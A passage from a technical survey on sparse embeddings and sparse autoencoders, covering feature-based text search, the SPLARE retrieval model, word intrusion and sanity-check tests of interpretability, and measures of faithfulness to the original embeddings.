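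They also labeled features more carefully than Shin and Kim did. They had a language model compare ten text excerpts that activated a feature with ten that did not, which discourages labels broad enough to fit both groups.

For the search test, the researchers wrote 30 to 50 properties for each of six collections of 10,000 texts, such as "the story includes time travel". Their program finds features whose labels match a property and ranks the texts by a weighted sum of those features. The strongest comparison method used OpenAI's dense embeddings, with a language model writing example phrases for each property. The table shows mean average precision, which is 1 when every matching text ranks above every other text.

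| Collection | Dense embeddings | Sparse features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed texts) | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The sparse features clearly beat the dense embeddings on three collections, roughly matched them on two and did worse on one. Combining the two worked best on every collection except the reasoning traces, so they seem to capture different things. In a search for texts showing a model stuck in a loop, the dense embeddings returned a text about corrupted memory, whereas the sparse features returned one that kept repeating *de la peur*.

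A feature could have a fitting label and still perform poorly. For prompts that ask for a fictional story, the best feature was labelled as a request for creative writing, but its precision was 0.11, compared with 0.72 for the dense embeddings. The label may correctly describe the texts that activate a feature, even if the feature stays inactive for many other texts with the same property.

Selecting features by label also changes how texts cluster. With dense embeddings, 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems clustered by subject, such as time or money. With only the features related to reasoning, they clustered by how people had written them, for instance with *first* and *then*. But neither the sparse features nor the dense embeddings sorted tweets by emotion. Similarity in a sparse space depends on how finely the autoencoder divides each topic. Jiang and colleagues explain that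 an autoencoder may have many features for sadness and few for surprise, which puts different kinds of sadness further apart than they should be.

The features can also reveal patterns nobody was looking for. In the training data of the language model Tulu 3, features for mathematics in the prompts often occurred with a feature for hope in the answers, because those answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Further tests showed that the finished model had learned to add the phrase, even to some programming answers. The main drawback is the computation required, since every text has to pass through a large language model first.

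### SPLARE: sparse features trained for search

SimLM's codes are an approximation of SimLM, and its dense vectors set the standard for judging them. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped that standard. Their model SPLARE follows the design of SPLADE but replaces the vocabulary with the features of an autoencoder. If $w_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on token $i$, before the removal of negative values, the text's value on that feature is

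$$u_j=\max_i\ \log\big(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{ij})\big)$$

The logarithm reduces the influence of very large values. The score of a passage for a question is the dot product of their codes.

The main version of SPLARE uses a ready-made autoencoder with about 131,000 features, attached to layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. Formal and colleagues freeze its encoder, discard its decoder and fine-tune the language model. The training loss rewards rankings that agree with those of a slower, more accurate model and penalizes codes with many active features. It does not include reconstruction error. In use, SPLARE keeps at most 40 features for a question and 400 for a passage.

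The fairest comparison is with a SPLADE model built on the same Llama model and trained in the same way. The scores are averages over collections of search tasks, out of 100.

| Tasks | SPLADE | SPLARE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| Multilingual | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| Computer code | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Questions in other languages, English passages | 56.2 | 58.6 |

SPLARE's advantage over SPLADE is small except when the question and passage are in different languages, where vocabulary items match poorly. For a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule, SPLARE's top features concerned India, colonial powers and military casualties, while SPLADE spread its weight over *Indian*, *Indians* and *indian* as separate dimensions. On code, SPLARE's features were often too general. In March 2026, SPLARE ranked among the ten best models on the multilingual tasks, though the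 best dense model in the comparison scored 70.9.

When there is no dense original to compare against, faithfulness depends on whether the feature labels are still accurate. The labels come from the autoencoder's features in the unmodified language model, but fine-tuning changes the vectors that reach the encoder. Formal and colleagues froze the encoder partly to keep the features interpretable. Freezing it fixes the direction each feature measures, but fine-tuning can still change which texts have large values in that direction, so a label that was accurate before training may need checking afterwards.

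### What applies to word vectors

The top-k rule works on any vectors. With word2vec, it could directly enforce the target of about ten active dimensions that Guillot and colleagues proposed, whereas SPINE controls sparsity indirectly, through averages. Inverse document frequency weighting would be just as easy to apply, using words instead of passages. Word codes also have overly common dimensions; Berend found atoms that were active for much of the vocabulary. Weighting might also narrow the gap that Templeton measured between sparse codes and the vectors rebuilt from them, although a method that works for search won't necessarily work for vector arithmetic.

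Labelling dimensions with a language model also works for word embeddings, if the model is given words that are inactive on a dimension as well as the words that activate it most. The model would have less information than in the sentence studies, because a list of words gives no context. Taking the maximum over tokens does not apply to static embeddings, which have only one vector per word.

The very wide spaces depend on large training sets. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarises evidence that reconstruction error falls predictably as autoencoders get more dimensions and training compute, and that larger language models need more dimensions to reach the same error. SPLARE's search scores rose steadily as the number of features grew from about 16,000 to a million. Those autoencoders were trained on vast numbers of tokens, while SPINE's original vocabulary had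 17,000 words.

With 12,288 dimensions and 32 active per word, each dimension would be active for an average of only 44 words in that vocabulary, compared with 10,000 sentences in the e5 study. If activity were as uneven as in that study, half of the dimensions would not be active for any word. A larger vocabulary helps only up to a point, because most of the added words are rare and have poorly estimated vectors. About a thousand to a few thousand dimensions therefore remains more realistic for word embeddings.

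## Tests of interpretability and of faithfulness

Most of the evidence that people can interpret sparse dimensions comes from word intrusion tests, and most of the evidence that a sparse space still reflects the original embeddings comes from reconstruction error, similarity ratings and task scores. A space can score well on any of these measures without having the property being tested. Several studies from 2026, mostly about sparse autoencoders for language models, show how this happens and suggest better tests.

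### What word intrusion leaves out

An intrusion question shows four or five of a dimension's top words, but the dimension may be active for thousands of words. In the 1,000-dimensional NNSE space, the average dimension had non-zero values for 1,818 words, so a question covered less than 0.3% of them. The other words may not share the top words' theme. This matters to anyone who looks up a single word, because most of its non-zero values are small.

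One remedy is to draw the words at random from all those active on the dimension. Trifonov and colleagues looked beyond the top-ranked sentences in their sparse sentence embeddings and found that, on some dimensions, every active sentence fitted the pattern. They don't report this for every dimension, so a good top ten doesn't guarantee that the other active sentences fit.

Word intrusion also scores each dimension separately, so a space made up of 1,000 copies of one readable dimension would get a perfect score. Shin and Kim used the average cosine between atoms to check that their units were distinct, but this average would hardly reveal such copies. Their largest network had 12,288 atoms, or about 75 million pairs. If every atom had one exact duplicate, only 6,144 pairs would have a cosine of 1, and the average would rise by less than 0.0001.

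It is better to count near-duplicate atoms directly, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does for dictionaries learned from an image model. It also counts atoms that are never active and measures how well dictionaries from different training runs agree. These properties can differ even when reconstruction is the same. At two dictionary sizes, top-k autoencoders with 32 active atoms explained 96% of the variance and had no duplicates, but one measure of agreement between runs was 0.90 at one size and 0.75 at the other.

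Very narrow dimensions also have an advantage in intrusion tests. Suppose someone picks 1,000 words at random from GloVe and makes a dimension for each. Every other word's value on that dimension is its cosine similarity to the chosen word, or 0 if the similarity is low. The dimension for *frog* would start with *frogs, toad, litoria* and *leptodactylidae*. People who know the words would probably find most of the intruders, although this procedure involves no learning beyond GloVe. Subramanian and colleagues saw the same problem in the extreme case of one SPINE unit per word. These random-word dimensions would be a useful control in future intrusion tests, because a score no higher than theirs would show only that related words lie close together.

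### Harder intruders

In small trials, Bourgeade, Muller and Van de Cruys (*Plongements Interprétables pour la Détection de Biais Cachés*, 2021) found the usual word intrusion test so easy that it could not distinguish most sparse models from one another. For a SPINE dimension with the top words *pius, pope, diocese, bishops*, the usual rule for choosing intruders might pick *sculptures* or *feedback*. Anyone would spot either word, whether the dimension stood for Catholicism or for religion in general.

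They therefore chose intruders that share a second topic with the top words. Their program looks at the dimensions other than the one being tested and finds the one where the top words have the highest median value. It then picks a word that is strong on this second dimension but in the bottom tenth of the dimension being tested. In the example, the second dimension has *baptist, jesus, christians* near the top, and the possible intruders include *judaism, mormon* and *buddhism*. A person can spot these intruders only if the dimension being tested is specifically about Catholicism.

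The table shows results for five ready-made sets of sparse vectors. Bourgeade and colleagues built NMF300 by factorising co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia, with non-negativity as the only constraint. The last column gives the average accuracy of simple classifiers on eight text-classification tasks.

| | Dimensions | Intruders found | All three judges agreed | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
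| NMF300 | 300 | 76% | 72% | 55.7% |
| NNSE | 300 | 79% | 74% | 60.1% |
| SPOWV | 1,000 | 38% | 34% | 64.9% |
| SPINE | 1,000 | 79% | 60% | 63.7% |
| *Word2Sense* | 2,250 | 65% | 56% | 63.8% |
| fastText (dense) | 300 | about chance, in a small trial | | 63.6% |

The three researchers were the only judges and tested just 50 dimensions per model, although they did not know which model each question came from. Chance could easily explain the differences among the top three scores, but not SPOWV's much lower score, which agrees with the earlier tests of 1,000-dimensional SPOWV codes. NMF300's result suggests that non-negative factorisation can give readable dimensions without a separate sparsity penalty.

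SPOWV had the least readable dimensions but the highest average accuracy, while NMF300 was near the top on readability and last on accuracy, so neither score can substitute for the other. The five models were built from different corpora with different methods, so the table can't show that one property causes the loss of the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and proposes a scale for grading the evidence for a feature's description. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature, moderate if the description predicts which new examples will activate it, and stronger if the description also separates the feature from similar ones. Ordinary word intrusion is near the weak end because it uses the most favourable words and an intruder that is easy to spot, so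 harder intruders provide stronger evidence.

### Coherence, categories and orthogonality

Automatic coherence scores rank whole models much as people do, but they also see only the top words and reward narrow or duplicate dimensions.

Matching dimensions to ready-made word categories avoids one of these problems, since the list of top words is as long as the category. Samadi and colleagues used a score of this kind on medical words but gave no chance level for it, though it can be estimated. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the top 62 words of a random ordering would include on average 62 × 62/20,000 = 0.19 words from a given category of 62. The score takes the best match over 93 categories and both ends of the dimension, and for a random ordering that best match will usually be two words, or about 3 points out of 100. The original dense vectors scored 8.6 and 9.6, so even their arbitrary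 axes scored well above a random ordering.

A commonsense knowledge base, which records facts such as "people use knives for cutting", would cover properties and uses as well as the types of thing in an ordinary category list. It would also supply a possible name for each dimension. But with thousands of candidate facts, a dimension's best match would look good by chance more often, so a comparison with shuffled words would be even more important.

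Researchers have also asked whether sparsity is what makes dimensions readable. *LISE* (2026) describes embeddings of speakers' voices with only 5 to 50 non-negative components, far fewer than the original dimensions. A space of thousands of sparse dimensions would suit voices poorly, because voices vary continuously and listeners can describe only a limited number of their characteristics. Sparsity reduces overlap between components in larger spaces, but *LISE* instead does this by penalising components that are not at right angles to one another.

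Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, compared sparsity and orthogonality in speaker embeddings, using SPINE, top-k and a third type of autoencoder called DINE. They found the two to be comparable ways of getting interpretable dimensions. They used automatic measures instead of human judges, both with and without known labels for the speakers. To decide which measures to trust, they checked them against a task-based measure they call typicality. They recommend MI-DCI, a supervised measure of how well a representation separates known properties, because it agreed well enough with typicality. The results may differ for words, since a vocabulary covers far more topics than a voice has describable qualities.

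### Controls with random parts

A measure of interpretability should give a lower score when part of the method is random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of this idea in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

In the first experiment, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made artificial vectors by adding up about 20 features at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 units and 20 active, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, all four explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and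 the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a method has found the real components. But this test is demanding. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed for recovery scales with $K\log(N/K)$, which here is $20\times\log(3200/20)\approx 102$, about the same as the 100 dimensions available. By the same measure, recovery should be easier for the five-atom codes that Arora and colleagues made from word vectors and much harder for the 2015 GloVe codes.

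In the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of the language model Gemma-2-2B and kept some parts random. One version had fixed random atoms, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, atoms could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. For one type of autoencoder, the fully trained version explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the other two 58% and 60%.

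In the interpretability test, a language model wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 texts. Another copy of the model used the description to judge which of 100 new texts activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths, so the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained features and 0.88 for the soft-frozen ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

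Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't confirm that the features are meaningful. But the soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks, because those atoms still had plenty of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting point leaves 36% of an atom's squared length free. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is enough for an atom to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction, compared with about 0.02 for a random atom. When the encoder was random and completely fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on the interpretability measure, so the measure does detect a fully random encoder.

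Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe word vectors and, as a control, on random vectors with the same mean and variance. They then compared how much variance the autoencoders explained at different levels of sparsity. GloVe differed less from its random control than artificial vectors made from a few sparse features did from theirs. This counts against the idea that GloVe vectors are simply sums of a few features, but it comes from a single training run and doesn't test whether people can interpret the dimensions.

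### Using readable dimensions to find flaws in a dataset

Another kind of test measures whether readable dimensions help someone discover something. Bourgeade and colleagues used such dimensions to look for hidden biases in datasets for training language programs. A classifier may get good results by learning an accidental pattern from the way people collected the data, such as a topic that happens to go with one answer.

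Their classifier takes the average sparse vector of a text as input. As in Templeton's classifier, the largest weights show which topics it relies on. For tasks with two texts, the input consists of both averages and their entry-by-entry absolute difference and product.

On film reviews, many of the strongest dimensions contained words of praise or complaint, as expected. But with NMF300, a dimension of famous singers (*shakira, lauper, mcentire, yearwood*) strongly predicted a positive review. Bourgeade and colleagues counted the names of people in the reviews and found that the dimension reflected a real but weak pattern, with a correlation of only 0.12 between the number of names and the verdict.

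In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, dimensions about leaked secrets and space travel predicted "no", and one about hurricanes predicted "yes". These patterns could reflect the kinds of questions people ask. However, always answering "yes" would be right about 62% of the time, and the best sparse vectors were right only 67% of the time, so these topics explain few of the answers.

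The most convincing example comes from the task of identifying how two passages of newspaper text relate. One dimension, with words such as *historian, researcher, critic* and *journalist*, helped predict that the second passage gives an example of the first. The examples were largely quotations, and signs of quotation appeared in a third of all such cases. A classifier trained on these texts might learn a habit of journalists that doesn't apply to other texts.

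The method was least successful on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Earlier researchers had shown that a program could label many of the pairs after seeing only one sentence of each, partly because of negations and extra prepositional phrases. The largest weights for SNLI belonged to many readable but unrelated dimensions, which did not reveal this flaw. Bourgeade and colleagues explain that their vectors capture mainly vocabulary, so flaws in sentence structure are harder to find. Readable dimensions can suggest where to look for flaws, but someone has to confirm each suggestion in the data, and a dataset may be flawed even if no dimension looks suspicious.

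### Agreement with the model, with people and with a task

A faithful representation also reproduces the original model's mistakes, so a change that improves performance on a task can reduce faithfulness. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, a method that removes signs of a text's language from multilingual embeddings. This helps a search program match texts on the same subject in different languages, but it makes the vectors less faithful because they lose information that the originals contained.

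Two spaces with equal scores can also differ widely. Suppose two classifiers choose between two answers and each is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes on different texts, they disagree on 40% of the texts. Similarity ratings allow even larger differences. Two spaces that each have a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings could in principle have a correlation of about zero with each other, since the lowest possible value is $2\times0.7^2-1=-0.02$. Real embeddings are unlikely to differ that much, but researchers can check by calculating the similarity of many word pairs in both spaces and correlating the results. This needs no human ratings, so it can cover the whole vocabulary.

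### How a small error changes the nearest neighbours

Reconstruction error compares the sparse space with its source, but even a very small error can change which words are closest. For example, a query word with the vector (1, 0) might have two neighbours of length one, (0.80, 0.60) and (0.78, 0.63), whose dot products with the query are 0.80 and 0.78. If a method rebuilds the first neighbour as (0.77, 0.60), its dot product falls to 0.77 and the second neighbour becomes the closer one. The squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009, less than 0.1% of the vector's squared length. With cosine similarity, the rebuilt vector's shorter length partly offsets the change, so the first coordinate must fall by just over 0.05 to reverse the order, a squared error of about 0.003.

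The autoencoders for the sentence models e5 and SimLM left far more of the variance unexplained, 7 to 19%. But the example puts the whole error along the direction of the query, where it changes the dot product most. If an error points in a random direction in 300 dimensions, on average only 1/300 of its squared length falls along the query. A squared error of 0.1 would then typically change the dot product by about 0.02, compared with 0.32 if it all lay along the query. Reconstruction error measures only the size of the errors, so it is the same in both cases.

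Neighbour overlap measures the effect directly. It is the share of a word's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its $k$ nearest in the sparse space. Prouteau and colleagues used the same count to compare training runs. The overlap depends on $k$. In the example above, it is 0 for $k=1$ and 1 for $k=2$, because the two nearest words swap places. Calculating the overlap for both the sparse codes and the vectors rebuilt from them is also useful, as Templeton did with analogies. The main papers on SPOWV and SPINE don't report neighbour overlap, although it takes very little computation.

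### Which predictions survive

Another test checks which properties of a word one can still predict from its vector. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two methods can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different predictions.

Two methods can have the same reconstruction error and sparsity but lead to different predictions. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). One method reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly, while another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and can use one active dimension per word. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, can then be used to predict a property that only the first word has. With a penalty of 0.5, the prediction for the first word is 0.5 from the original vectors, 0.69 from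 the first method's vectors and 0.5 from the second's. For a property that only the second word has, the two methods' predictions for that word are swapped.

Deshpande also shows when every such prediction stays the same. If the rows of $X$ are the original vectors and the rows of $\hat X$ the new ones, this happens exactly when

$$XX^{\top}=\hat X\hat X^{\top}$$

which means that every pair of vectors keeps its dot product. Rotations meet this condition. Non-negative sparse codes can't meet it if any two original vectors have a negative dot product, because the dot product of two non-negative codes is never negative. Some predictions must therefore change when a regression uses the codes in place of such vectors, at least if it keeps the same penalty and doesn't first subtract the mean.

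Deshpande then trained autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 small with an extra loss that penalized changes to the model's predictions. In three pairs of runs, this reduced those changes by about 11%, with almost the same reconstruction error as ordinary training. Of a large set of random properties, 67 to 69% became clearly easier to preserve, but 9 to 10% became clearly harder. In a test on a second model, the extra loss didn't make the features match known concepts better, so making an autoencoder more faithful doesn't necessarily make it more interpretable.

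### Predictions from an unchanged model

These regressions learn new weights for the rebuilt vectors. A stricter test passes the rebuilt vectors to a model trained on the originals, without retraining it. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) do this with language models. They replace the vectors at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions, run the remaining layers unchanged, and compare the next-word predictions with and without the replacement.

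They also derive a guarantee, which they call a certificate. Let $R(M)$ be the original model's average loss on new text and $R(h)$ the loss with reconstructions that use only features seen in a calibration sample. Then

$$R(M)\le R(h)+\epsilon+\Delta\eta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature missing from the sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. Further terms allow for the limited amount of test data. The certificate is informative if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from guessing every word with equal probability.

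The original Llama-3-8B has a loss of 5.3 bits, compared with 17.0 bits for guessing. The bounds in the table assume unlimited test data.

| Layer | Loss with reconstructions | Change in loss | Same top prediction | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 0.8% | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 67% | 7.2 |

The autoencoder at layer 4 fails completely. The one at layer 20 gets an informative certificate even though the model's top prediction changes almost two-thirds of the time, so the certificate sets a low standard. The rate of agreement is easier to interpret, and even at layer 30 a third of the top predictions change. The choice of layer had a much weaker effect in GPT-2 small.

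Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also ran a control that kept the number and size of the active values but assigned them to the wrong features. The loss rose sharply in all three models, so the result doesn't depend on sparsity alone. As they point out, this doesn't show that people can interpret the features, because shuffling would harm an uninterpretable dictionary too.

A similar test for word embeddings would train a classifier on the original vectors, run it without retraining on vectors rebuilt from the sparse codes, and count how many answers change. The 2015 study of SPOWV and the 2018 study of SPINE instead trained new classifiers on the sparse codes. This shows whether the codes are useful, but not whether the original classifier would give the same answers on the rebuilt vectors.

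Reconstruction error also affects experiments that edit a vector, such as Shin and Kim's changes to search queries. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that separates the edit from the error. If $x$ is the original vector, $z$ its code, $z'$ the edited code and $D$ the dictionary, the edited vector is

$$x'=x+D(z'-z)$$

Suppose a query has the vector (0.6, 0.8), its code rebuilds it as (0.5, 0.8), and the unit to switch off contributes (0, 0.8). Rebuilding from the other units gives (0.5, 0), which includes the error of 0.1 in the first coordinate. The formula gives (0.6, 0), so only the edit has changed the vector. The result may still be unlike any vector the model would produce from real text, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size.
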